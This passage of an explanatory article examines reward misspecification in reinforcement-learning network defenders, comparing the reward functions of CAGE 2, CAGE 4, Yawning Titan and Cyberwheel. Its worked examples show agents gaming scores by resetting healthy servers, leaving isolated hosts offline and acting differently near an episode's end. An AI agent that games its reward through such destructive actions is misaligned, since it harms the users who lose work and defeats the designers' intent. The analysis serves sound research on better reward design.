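# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning for network defence: agents that score well by causing needless downtime or data loss

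## How a learning network defender works and is scored

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to detect and respond to attacks on a computer network at machine speed, with little or no human direction. Many researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. People write the scoring rule, called the reward function. If they take care to count intruders but not to measure lost service, an agent can score well by resetting or cutting off machines that no one had attacked. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which a reward function ranks behaviours differently from how its designers would.

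*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found no learning network defender in operational use, and *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) reported the same. Most of what researchers know about how these agents behave comes from simulated networks.

### A false alarm on a file server

In a hypothetical design office, staff keep their drawings on a file server. Late in the afternoon, an employee copies several hundred files at once, and the intrusion detector raises a false alarm because thieves also copy files that way. A defending agent responds by resetting the server to an image that the administrators saved at noon. No intruder controls the server before or after the reset, and the agent's score falls by about a point or stays the same, but the staff lose an afternoon's work.

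In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the full condition of the network, including every machine, every running program and every foothold an intruder has. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as an alarm on one server. An *action* is something the agent does, such as resetting that server. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it. An *episode* is one run of the simulation from start to finish, divided into discrete time steps. The agent receives a reward after each step.

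The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard formula, which written out is:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, from none at γ = 0 to the same weight as the next reward at γ = 1.

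Hicks and colleagues also offer a typical set of rewards: −2 when an intruder holds a host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Under these rewards, over ten steps with γ at 0.9, an agent that resets the healthy file server at once and then does nothing has a return of about −0.45. If it did nothing throughout, its return would be about 0.65. If an intruder held the server for all ten steps and the agent did not respond, the return would be about −12.4. The needless reset therefore lowers the return by 1.1 points, whether it destroyed an afternoon's drawings or nothing at all. Under a reward that counts only compromised machines, the reset carries no penalty, and since some alarms are genuine, resetting after every alarm can raise the average score.

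### Gyms, attackers and ordinary users

An agent that learns from its mistakes cannot safely learn on a live network. Researchers therefore train it in a cyber gym, which either simulates a network in abstract form or emulates one by running real software on virtual machines. The defender in a gym is the blue agent and the attacker is the red agent. Some gyms add green agents, which represent ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues warn that without green agents, a blue agent may learn to defend successfully while badly disrupting normal traffic.

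The most widely studied gym is CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released together with a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. The second, CAGE 2, ran from April to July 2022, according to *CAGE Challenge* by TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes the fourth, in which several blue agents protect a military base that coordinates drones and are penalised when green agents cannot do their work.

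Three other gyms recur in the literature. Yawning Titan reduces a network to a graph of nodes, and the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) criticises its actions as too abstract to match a real defender's. PrimAITE, which the British defence company QinetiQ built, includes firewall rules, network traffic and green agents, according to *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency* (2024). Cyberwheel lets researchers train an agent in simulation, then test it on virtual machines with the same configuration, as *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

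### The CAGE 2 network

Most of the evidence on disruptive defenders comes from CAGE 2, in which the defender protects a factory's network. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) counts 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines, User0 to User4. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the factory's production depends. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that firewalls block direct connections from the user machines to the operational subnet, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise servers.

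*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account, describes an attack in five steps. Red discovers the hosts on a subnet, scans one of them for services, exploits a weakness to get in, escalates its access to administrator level and disrupts the host. Red begins every episode in control of User0 and blue cannot evict it from there, so a reset never ends the attack and at best pushes red back to User0.

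Red comes in three versions. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and goes straight to the operational server. Meander explores one subnet thoroughly before it moves to the next. Sleep does nothing, and the organisers included it to test whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat. Episodes last a fixed 30, 50 or 100 steps because no event counts as a final victory for the defender.

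At each step, blue picks one of 145 actions. Two (do nothing and monitor the whole network) need no target. The rest are eleven actions that blue can take on any of the 13 hosts: analyse, remove, restore and eight kinds of decoy.

Suppose that, midway through an attack, red has broken into an enterprise server with ordinary user rights and now tries to escalate them. In the same step, blue responds to an alarm from the previous step by trying to remove the intruder from that server. If the removal takes effect first, red has nothing left to escalate and must break in again. If the escalation takes effect first, the removal fails, and only a restore will then get red out. The simulator then computes the reward, gives blue a new observation and advances to the next step.

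Published accounts differ on whether the attacker (red) or the defender (blue) moves first. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) describe blue as moving first, based on the documentation and source code, and call this order strange. Bates and colleagues describe red moving first as the standard. The order affects what can be learned from a score. Bates and colleagues give the example of a network in which red takes a third node and blue cleans one up before the step ends, so the reward reflects two compromised nodes although there were briefly three. A defender that constantly cleans up after break-ins can therefore be hard to distinguish by score alone from one that prevents them.

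### What the defensive actions do

The main actions differ far more in their effect on users than on the attacker. The table describes how they would work on a real network.

| Action | Attacker | Users | Data written since the last backup | Forensic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Loses ordinary user-level access; keeps administrator access | Notice little, since the host keeps running | Stays | Running malware and its traces in memory disappear; most of the disk stays |
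| Restore | Loses all access to the host, but can break in again | Lose the host while it resets | Disappears unless a copy exists elsewhere | Logs and malware on the disk disappear unless someone copies them first |
| Isolate | Loses remote control; malware already on the host may keep running | Lose the host's services until someone reconnects it | Stays, but out of reach over the network | Stays, including memory if the machine remains on |
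| Decoy | Wastes time on a fake service and may reveal itself | Notice almost nothing | Stays | Grows, because the decoy can record the attempt |

Oesch and colleagues list isolating hosts among the responses that training environments offer, but CAGE 2 has no isolate action. Restore also weakens blue's own defence, because it wipes any decoys on the host.

The simulation mostly leaves out harm to users. Le and Stadler's formal model of CAGE 2 tracks three things about each host: the attacker's level of access, the services running, and what the attacker has learned about those services. When blue restores a host, its normal services return within the same step. The model includes no downtime after a restore and no user files to lose. The score can reflect a restore's effect on users only through a fixed penalty for the action, which is the same for an idle workstation as for a busy file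 server. Kiely and colleagues nevertheless state blue's objective as minimising red's presence while maintaining network functionality.

### What the defender cannot see

Blue never sees the true state. In CAGE 2 it receives 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four describe recent activity, such as a scan or an exploit, and the other two describe the access the attacker appears to have. Le and Stadler put the number of possible states at around 10³⁹. They treat the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a formal model in which the agent acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation.

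For the file server, the belief that matters is the chance that the alarm is genuine. Suppose that intruders hold one server in a hundred, and that the detector catches 95% of them but also raises false alarms on 5% of healthy servers. Only about 16% of alarms would then be genuine, so most resets in response to them would hit healthy machines. An agent can often investigate before it acts (in CAGE 2, by analysing the host), but that takes up a step in which a real attacker could advance.

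CAGE 2 makes attacks easy for the defender to detect. *Automated Cyber Defence* reports that routine monitoring misses about 5% of infections and that analysing a host always finds them, while Oesch and colleagues say that the defender sees every attacker action by default. They considered much lower detection rates realistic: 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. They extended CybORG so that researchers could set such rates, and proposed detectors that also produce false positives.

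In Le and Stadler's model, every alarm follows a real attempt by the attacker, though a healthy host can still trigger one if the attempt failed, for instance against a decoy. The model has no alarms caused by legitimate activity, such as an employee copying files, so a defender trained on it would get no practice in telling such activity from theft.

### Wrong reward, poor learning and simulator error

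Reward misspecification is a property of the scoring rule and exists before training starts. An agent trained under a misspecified rule may then engage in *reward hacking*, earning high reward while failing the intended goal. A single mistaken reset does not establish either, since a careful human analyst might have made the same call given the same ambiguous alarm. It is reasonable to suspect them when an agent routinely resets healthy machines and scores well for it.

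Even then, two other explanations are possible. The agent may have learned badly and never discovered that a milder response would have earned more reward. Or the simulator may misrepresent real networks, so that a policy that makes sense in training does harm outside it. Blaming the reward requires arguing that an agent following the policy that earns the most reward, in an accurate simulator, would still reset the healthy server.

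Poor learning is common. All the CAGE 2 entries faced the same reward and simulator, yet over 100 steps against B-line, the 95% confidence interval for the mean score was −11.8 to −11.0 for one entry and −31.3 to −29.1 for another. Even the top of the leaderboard cannot serve as a benchmark for perfect learning. Le and Stadler count more than 35 methods for CAGE 2 and note that almost all rely on heuristics, with no proof that any of them is close to optimal. If one of these agents resets too often, the cause could be poor learning as well as its reward.

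In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) reviewed the CAGE 2 simulator's code and found several bugs. Some decoys did not work as intended, blue was much less likely to detect an exploit on certain hosts, and only some types of exploit reliably triggered one of the rewards. Their developer guide, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, adds that the remove action always reported success, whether or not it had worked. An agent trained on that version could not tell from that report whether remove, its mildest remedy, had worked, and might well have learned to restore instead. To an observer, this would look just like reward hacking. Emerson and colleagues fixed these bugs and also wrote MiniCAGE, a much faster version of the same environment, which Bates and colleagues later used for their experiments.

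More realistic software does not remove the problem. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained an intrusion detector on traffic from an emulated office network, where it caught nearly all data theft and lateral movement. Its performance collapsed when they tested it on traffic in which browsers were flooding the internal name server with harmless queries. These queries made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 network flows. The study tested a detector, not a defending agent, but an agent that relied on such a detector would be acting on bad information even if its reward were well written.

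Hicks and colleagues similarly distinguish the *virtualisation gap*, where the simulated network, users or attackers differ from real ones, from the *modelling gap*, where designers poorly translate the problem into observations, actions and rewards. Missing green agents are part of the virtualisation gap, but they also limit what a reward can measure. A gym without users can't count lost working hours, so a designer who wants to penalise downtime has to guess a fixed penalty for each reset or build the users first.

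## What published reward functions charge for lost service and lost data

A gym's reward function is usually a short list of numbers that anyone can read before training an agent. A reader can check whether it penalises a disruptive action once or for as long as the disruption lasts, whether the penalty depends on who uses the host, and whether there is any penalty for losing data.

Penalties from different gyms are not directly comparable. Multiplying every reward in a gym by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a penalty of 10 is large or small only relative to the other rewards and penalties in that gym. By choosing these values, designers in effect decide, for example, how many steps of an intruder's presence are as bad as one reset.

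### One price per action

The CAGE 2 reward consists only of penalties, so the best possible score is zero. According to Foley and colleagues, the defender loses 0.1 at each step for every ordinary host on which red has administrator access, and 1 for every such server. It loses 10 when red disrupts the operational server, and 1 each time the defender restores a machine. They list no penalty for analysing a host, removing an intruder or setting up a decoy. The defender also loses nothing while an intruder has only ordinary user rights.

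One restore carries the same penalty as leaving red in control of a user machine for ten steps, or of a server for one step. The penalty is the same for every machine, including the operational server. Blue loses 10 points if red puts that server out of action, but only 1 if blue restores it, even though a restore would also interrupt production on a real network. The simulation has no downtime or user files, so neither can add to the penalty.

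Yawning Titan has a longer list of penalties and rewards, which Bates and colleagues reproduce in part from its public code repository. The defender loses 10 points for isolating a node, 1 for restoring one and none for reconnecting one. Adding a deceptive node loses 8 points. Reducing a node's vulnerability loses 0.5 but earns a bonus of four times the reduction, and doing nothing earns 0.5. The defender can also be rewarded for how the episode ends, but *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*, published by the British defence laboratory Dstl, sets the rewards for losing and for surviving to the last step to zero by default.

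The penalty of 10 suggests that the designers considered isolation much more disruptive than a reset. But the agent receives it only once, whether the node stays offline for one step or ninety. The listed rewards also give the agent a small incentive to leave the node offline, since a step spent reconnecting it earns nothing and an idle step earns 0.5. Bates and colleagues note that the full reward function has further terms and caveats, so this incentive may not exist in every configuration.

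Yawning Titan also subtracts 1 for each compromised node, but only once red holds more than 30% of the network. On a 50-node network, red could hold 15 nodes without any penalty to the defender, but taking a sixteenth would bring a penalty of 16 per step. The reward therefore gives the defender no immediate reason to evict red below the threshold, and above it the penalty of 1 for a reset is small compared with the penalty for compromised nodes.

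### Four sources of bias in the CAGE 2 reward

Bates and colleagues identify four features of the CAGE 2 reward that could lead an agent towards a poor policy:

- All compromised user machines cost the same, although they differ in their vulnerabilities and therefore in what red can do next. The same is true of the enterprise servers.
- A compromised enterprise server and a compromised operational server both cost 1 per step, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to causing the disruption that costs 10.
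- A compromised operational host costs 0.1 per step, the same as a user machine, although an attacker there has fewer steps left before it reaches the operational server. The standard attackers do not exploit this, but a different one might.
- A restore costs as much as one step of a compromised server or ten steps of a compromised user machine. This favours restoring servers over user machines, although red has to go through the user machines to reach its target.

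They give inconsistent penalties for a compromised operational host: 0.1 when discussing that host and 1 when discussing restores. The values that Foley and colleagues give support 0.1.

The first three features are arguably more of a problem for learning than for the reward itself. An agent maximises its return over the whole episode, so if it learned perfectly, it would anticipate the penalty of 10 and protect the operational server more urgently than an enterprise server. Equal penalties along the way could still mislead an agent that learns imperfectly. The penalty for a restore, by contrast, affects which policy is best however well the agent learns.

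None of the four features concerns users. Bates and colleagues were looking for ways in which the reward misjudges the attacker's progress.

### Charging for lost work

CAGE 4 has no fixed penalty for a restore. TTCP's documentation describes a network with a green agent on every host. These agents do local work, try to reach services on other machines, or sleep. Blue loses points when a green agent cannot do its work or uses a compromised service, and when red disrupts a host.

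Defensive actions also take time. A restore lasts five steps, a removal three, and an analysis or a decoy two, and blue cannot cancel an action once it has begun. While blue restores a host, the user there cannot work, and blue receives a penalty for each failed attempt. A reset that interrupts nobody's work carries no penalty. The penalty for failed work is the same whether blue's reset or red's sabotage caused it, so the agent can compare the two harms directly, which the CAGE 2 reward does not allow.

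Penalties depend on the network zone and the stage of the mission. Each episode has a preparatory phase followed by two missions, one in each of two deployed networks. In the first network's operational zone, the agent loses 1 point each time local work fails during preparation and 10 points each time it fails during that network's mission. Restoring a host takes five steps, so if its user tried to work in every step, the agent would lose 5 points during preparation or 50 during the mission. At headquarters, the penalty for failed local work is 1 point throughout the episode.

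Blue can also block traffic between zones, which takes one step. The block itself carries no penalty, but blue loses points whenever it stops a green agent from making a connection that the mission allows. During preparation, for example, blue loses 5 points when a user in the contractor network cannot reach a service. The longer such a block lasts, the more failures it is likely to cause. Blue loses no points for blocking a link that the mission policy has already closed, because green agents do not try to use it.

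This measures disruption much better than a flat penalty does, but it has gaps. During a mission, failed access to a service carries no penalty in the operational zone running that mission, although users there may still connect to one another. If the design office's file server were in that zone, resetting it could incur a penalty of 10 points per step for the server's own user but none for colleagues who could not open their drawings. Green agents also choose services at random, so the reward cannot reflect that staff depend on some servers far more than others.

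The reward does not count lost data either. Local work succeeds or fails one step at a time and creates no files that a reset could destroy. An agent trained in CAGE 4 could learn that resetting the file server interrupts people for five steps, but not that it erases their afternoon's work. The agent would at least encounter false alarms like the one in the design office, since about 1% of green agents' actions trigger one.

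Charging for the duration of a disruption predates CAGE 4. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, trained agents to protect a critical server on a software-defined network, in which a central program controls how traffic flows. Their network had 100 nodes. At each step, the agent could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing. Its reward at step t was normally:

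rₜ = 1 − α(Uₜ/N)βᵗ − Cₜkβᵗ − m

Here Uₜ is the number of nodes that cannot reach the critical server, N is the total number of nodes, and Cₜ is the number of newly compromised nodes, each of which carries a penalty of k. A fixed penalty, m, applies only when the agent moves the server. The constants α and β are at least 1, and a β above 1 makes the penalties grow over time, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. If red captures the critical server or the agent attempts an invalid action, the reward is −1 instead.

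With α and β both equal to 1, each unreachable node reduces the reward by 0.01 per step, so a node cut off for 50 steps reduces it by 0.5 in total. The agent therefore has a continuing incentive to reconnect the node, unlike in Yawning Titan. In one version of the task, the best policy that Han and colleagues found isolated four nodes and preserved 92 of the 100. But every node counts equally, so the penalty for losing contact with a shared file server is the same as for a spare laptop.

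The formula can also go wrong if β is above 1, because the penalties for unreachable nodes then keep growing while the reward for losing the critical server stays at −1. For example, if α were 1, β were 1.1 and 18 nodes were cut off, the reward for keeping the critical server safe would have fallen below −1 by step 26, so losing it would score better. Whether this could happen in practice depends on the constants and the episode's length.

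A reward function can also include disruption in the penalty for each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties* (Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) includes the loss from interrupting legitimate operations in that penalty.

### Rewards that leave disruption to the user of the gym

Cyberwheel can penalise actions by duration, but its baseline reward does not. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) explain that each action has an immediate reward and a recurring one that continues to count later in the episode. A recurring penalty would be a natural way to discourage needless isolation. But in the version they describe, the defender can only deploy a decoy, remove a decoy or do nothing. The immediate penalties for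 these actions are 20, 1 and 0 points respectively, and all the recurring rewards are zero.

This baseline therefore has no penalty for restoring or isolating a host. It does count some damage by the attacker, Red, whose final action might be encrypting a system or stealing data. That action has a value of 50, which counts against the defender if the target is a real host and in its favour if the target is a decoy. Anyone who added a restore action would have to decide how much to penalise the resulting downtime and data loss. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) presents the ease of redefining the reward as one of Cyberwheel's features.

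Bates and colleagues list PrimAITE among the gyms with heavily shaped rewards, which have many added incentives and penalties, but they do not give its reward values. The table compares the other five.

| Reward function | Charge for disruption by the defender | By act or by duration | Depends on who uses the host | Counts data lost in a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | 1 per restore | Act | No | No |
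| Yawning Titan | 10 per isolation, 1 per restore, 0 per reconnection | Act | No | No |
| CAGE 4 | 0 to 10 for each failed task or connection | Duration, through repeated failures | Partly, by zone and mission phase | No |
| Software-defined network, Han and colleagues | A share of the reward for each unreachable node, and a fixed cost for moving the server | Duration for unreachable nodes; act for moving the server | No | No |
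| Cyberwheel baseline | None for restoring or isolating, which the defender cannot do | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Where the numbers come from

Designers often give a reason for including a penalty but not for its size. Bates and colleagues call the Yawning Titan values arbitrary and find no clear justification for them. They also had difficulty justifying the values in a simplified reward they wrote for their own experiments, which gives a penalty of 0.5 for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy. They reasoned that a restore resets a whole node, which is more disruptive than a decoy briefly disturbing one of its services. This supports a larger penalty for the restore, but not one exactly twice as large, and they describe the decoy penalty as arbitrary too.

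TTCP explains that penalties in CAGE 4 change during a mission because some hosts become more critical. It does not explain in the documentation why the penalty for a failed task in the operational zone is multiplied by ten during a mission rather than by three or fifty.

Cybersecurity experts provided the baseline reward values for Cyberwheel. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that setting such values becomes a heavy burden for experts as networks and agents grow more complex, so they asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to revise the values for a more "proactive" defender. One revision changed the immediate reward for deploying a decoy from -20 points to +20, with a recurring reward of 2. Another gave deploying a decoy an immediate penalty of 5 and a recurring penalty of 0.5. Both gave doing nothing an immediate penalty of 5 and a recurring penalty of 1.

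The gyms differ even on whether they reward a defender for leaving a network alone. Doing nothing earns points in Yawning Titan, scores zero in Cyberwheel's baseline and loses points in both revised versions. Penalties for deception vary just as widely. A decoy carries no penalty in CAGE 2 and half the penalty of a restore in the simplified reward of Bates and colleagues, while adding a deceptive node in Yawning Titan carries eight times the penalty of a restore. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the actions, since adding a whole node is a bigger change than starting a fake service. But an agent that resets machines instead of using decoys may be doing so only because the reward penalises resets less.

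Even an arbitrary flat penalty per restore would be a reasonable approximation of the harm on a network of identical workstations that reset in a minute and keep all their files elsewhere. It approximates the harm poorly when hosts differ greatly in how many people use them, how long they take to recover and how much unsaved work they hold. The design office has both kinds of machine, so no single restore penalty suits them all.

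### Why prices do not predict behaviour

A reward function can show that a harm carries little or no penalty, but not how often a trained agent will cause it. That also depends on how often attacks occur, how reliable the alarms are, what other actions are available and how well the agent learns. Even a reset with no penalty uses up a step that the agent could have used for another action. Bates and colleagues found that agents trained with no penalty for restores could use them less often than agents trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward, the opposite of what the penalties alone would suggest.

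How the reward is divided among agents also matters. In CAGE 4, five blue agents share one reward, so an agent that resets a host receives the same score as the four that did not. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2025), Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues gave each agent only the part of the reward that came from its own actions and subnet, without changing the total. The agents learned more slowly and scored substantially worse. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that agents with fewer responsibilities received too little feedback to learn from.

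A trained agent's score also does not show whether the agent disrupted users needlessly. The CAGE 4 leaderboard uses only the mean reward, so an entry that lost 100 points because its own resets stopped people working would tie with one that lost 100 points to the attacker. TTCP reserved the right to remove entries that exploited a mechanism for an unfair advantage, but identifying needless disruption requires checking which hosts each agent reset or cut off, and whether an intruder was on those hosts at the time.

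## Why maximising such a reward can mean resetting or isolating healthy hosts

An agent that maximises its reward will restore a host whenever the penalty for restoring it is smaller than the expected penalty for leaving it alone. If the restore penalty is low and alarms are unreliable, most of the machines it resets can be healthy.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that an intruder holds a host with probability p. The intruder costs the defender c points per step and would stay for D steps if the agent did nothing. Restoring the host costs k points. The agent therefore loses k points if it restores the host and pcD points on average if it does not, so restoring pays when:

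p > k/(cD)

For a server with c = 1, D = 10 and k = 1, the threshold is 0.1. If one alarm in five is genuine, p is 0.2. Over 100 alarms, the agent loses 100 points by restoring every server and 200 by restoring none. It scores better by restoring them all, although 80 of the 100 are healthy.

Suppose the downtime from each reset actually does 5 points of damage to the organisation. The threshold should then be 0.5, and the agent should leave all 100 servers alone. By restoring them, it does 500 points of damage to avoid 200. The agent has estimated the risk correctly and found the policy that earns the most reward, so the only fault is the value of k. The design office's detector would lead to the same mistake, because the proportion of its alarms that are genuine is about 0.16, which is above 0.1 but well below 0.5.

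The rule leaves out several things that change the threshold. Discounting reduces the weight of an intruder's future damage, so with γ at 0.9 the threshold for the server rises from 0.1 to about 0.15. If the attack would spread from the server and do another 10 points of damage elsewhere, the threshold would fall to 0.05. The rule also assumes that a restore keeps the intruder out for good, but red in CAGE 2 always keeps its foothold on User0 and can attack again. If red were back on the server after two steps, the restore would save only 2 points and the threshold would be 0.5.

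A restore also uses a step. If the best alternative use of a step is worth q points, the threshold becomes (k + q)/(cD). This may help explain why agents that Bates and colleagues trained with no penalty for restores could still use them sparingly.

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) models a service that runs on several nodes, each with a controller that receives only intrusion alerts. At every step, the controller either waits or recovers the node. If it waits, it loses η points when an intruder holds the node, where η is at least 1, and nothing when the node is healthy. If it recovers the node, it always loses 1 point. Nodes can crash, and attackers can return after a recovery. Under mild assumptions, including that serious alerts are more likely during an intrusion, the paper proves that an optimal controller recovers a node exactly when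 its estimated probability that the node is compromised reaches a threshold. If η exaggerated the harm of an intruder relative to that of a recovery, the controller would recover nodes on too little evidence.

These calculations treat break-ins as random. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) instead models recovery as a game between attacker and defender, which matters because a real attacker can adapt. An attacker who learned that every alarm triggers a reset could set off alarms on purpose to make the defender take down its own network.

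### How needless disruption becomes the best policy

In the server example, the penalty was too small. A reward can also leave out a harm entirely, as the CAGE 2 reward does with lost files.

Suppose that resetting the design office's file server causes 1 point of downtime and destroys an afternoon's drawings worth another 4. The agent could avoid losing the drawings by spending a step copying them first. With p at 0.2 and the other values as before, the expected losses are:

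| Response | Loss under the reward | Loss including the drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Reset at once | 1 | 5 |
| Copy the files, then reset | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Leave the server alone | 2 | 2 |

Copying first is best for the staff, but its only effect on the reward is an expected loss of 0.2 points, because it gives a possible intruder another step on the server. The agent also has no reason to prefer a reset just after a backup, when little data would be lost, to one at the end of the afternoon.

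A one-off penalty for isolation, like the one in Yawning Titan, causes a different problem. Suppose that isolating a server carries a penalty of 2 points, that each step offline does 0.5 points of actual harm to users, and that p is 0.3. Leaving the server connected has an expected loss of 3 points, so the agent isolates it. This would be sensible if someone could check the server and reconnect it within four steps, because the actual harm would be 2 points. But once the agent has incurred the penalty, it gains nothing by reconnecting the server and exposes it to another attack. If 40 steps remain, the policy that maximises the reward leaves the server offline for all of them, doing 20 points of actual harm.

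Even a reward that accurately penalises every step of downtime can fail near the end of an episode, because harm after the last step does not count. For example, suppose that an alarm has an even chance of being genuine and that a real intruder would steal files in the next step, for a penalty of 2 points. The agent can prevent the theft by isolating the server, but this takes the server offline for 20 steps, with a penalty of 0.3 points for each. Early in the episode, isolation would lose 6 points and staying connected would lose an expected 1 point, so the agent leaves the server connected. Three steps before the end, isolation would lose only 0.9 points under the reward, so the agent isolates the server, even though the full downtime still does 6 points of harm.

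How much harm falls outside the episode depends on how much real time a step represents. Hicks and colleagues point out that a fixed episode length and a discount factor both typically assume that every step takes the same amount of real time. If a step represents a minute, a 100-step episode ends before a server that takes two hours to rebuild comes back online.

If the penalty for a reset is too small, the agent can also learn to reset hosts instead of diagnosing them. Suppose p, the probability that a host is compromised, is 0.2, and any intruder is close to its target, so the agent would lose 5 points by delaying one step and 20 by never responding. With a penalty of 1 for a reset, resetting at once loses 1 point. Analysing the host first, and resetting it only if there is an intruder, loses 1.2 points on average, and doing nothing loses 4. The agent therefore resets the host without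 analysing it, even though the host is healthy four times out of five. If the penalty were 5, resetting at once would lose 5 points and analysing first would lose only 2 on average, so the agent would analyse first. With no penalty, analysing first would never be worthwhile, because it would delay the response and there would be no penalty to avoid.

This also weakens the original server example. A one-step delay there loses only 1 point, so analysing first loses 0.4 points on average, compared with 1 for an immediate reset. An agent with a reliable way to analyse hosts would avoid all 80 needless resets, even with the restore penalty set too low. The low penalty does the most damage when analysis is slow or unreliable, or when the attacker moves quickly.

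### When the penalty for a restore is too high

Raising the penalty to prevent needless resets can make the agent ignore real intrusions. If restoring a server does 5 points of harm but the penalty is 8, the agent's threshold is 0.8 when it should be 0.5. With p at 0.7, the agent ignores 100 alarms and leaves 70 intruders in place. They do 700 points of damage, whereas restoring all 100 servers would have done 500.

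A flat penalty can be too low for one machine and too high for another. In CAGE 2, the agent loses only 0.1 points per step for a compromised workstation, so with ten steps left and a restore penalty of 1, it gains nothing by restoring the workstation, even when an intruder is certainly present. If the workstation has no local files, the actual harm from resetting it might be worth only 0.2 points, and a reset would be justified whenever p exceeded 0.2. The agent would therefore leave intruders on workstations while needlessly resetting file servers. Raising the penalty would protect the servers from these resets but make the agent neglect workstations even more. The rule leaves out the spread of the attack, so it overstates this neglect for workstations that lead to more valuable machines.

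The end of an episode can also favour inaction. When a restore has a fixed penalty and an intruder's damage builds up over time, the threshold for restoring rises as fewer steps remain. In the last step, restoring a server saves at most 1 point and incurs a 1-point penalty, so the agent has no incentive to evict a late intruder. *Intrusion Tolerance* has a similar result, in which the threshold rises as a node's next scheduled recovery approaches. Waiting makes sense there because the scheduled recovery will remove the intruder anyway, whereas the end of a training episode does not remove an intruder from a real network.

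### Whether a simplified reward can be safe

Every reward function in these gyms is a simplification of what an organisation wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when maximising such a simplification, or *proxy*, could be guaranteed not to make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, with J for a policy's expected return, there are policies π and π′ such that:

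J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The server example meets this definition. Restoring all 100 servers scores higher than ignoring every alarm under the proxy (−100 versus −200), but lower under the true reward (−500 versus −200).

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable. If the agent can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. They first argue this for policies with memory. If the two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent could choose between these two policies at the start of each episode, taking the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Its expected return would rise steadily with λ under both rewards.

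Suppose an agent that resets a host after every alarm ties with the coin-tossing agent at λ = 0.8 under the proxy, but at λ = 0.4 under the true reward. A coin-tossing agent with λ = 0.6 then does worse than the resetting agent under the proxy and better under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy ties with the coin-tossing agent at the same λ under both rewards, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory, and show that it still holds among only those policies that score close to the maximum.

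There are exceptions when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one would make it prefer cleaning that room to cleaning both of the others. Roughly, a designer can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail that remains. The smallest penalty for harm in CAGE 2 is 0.1 points, for one step in which a workstation is compromised. By analogy, all the downtime and lost data that the reward omits would have to matter less than that one step, which is implausible if the lost data includes an afternoon's drawings.

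Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either of them. The CAGE 4 reward, which penalises interrupted work, is almost certainly hackable too, because it omits lost data. A designer therefore cannot use the definition to tell a fairly good reward from a bad one.

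*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the way human analysts currently respond. An agent trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the analysts would have ignored the 100 server alarms, losing 200 points of true reward. An agent that resets every server loses 500 points, so it is reward hacking. But if the analysts already reset every server, the same agent is not reward hacking by this definition, even though its resets are just as needless.

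*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this test to prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy for a proxy reward corrected with feedback earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This would be a useful minimum standard for a network defender, provided that someone could judge the actual harm caused by its resets.

### Whether more capable agents do more harm

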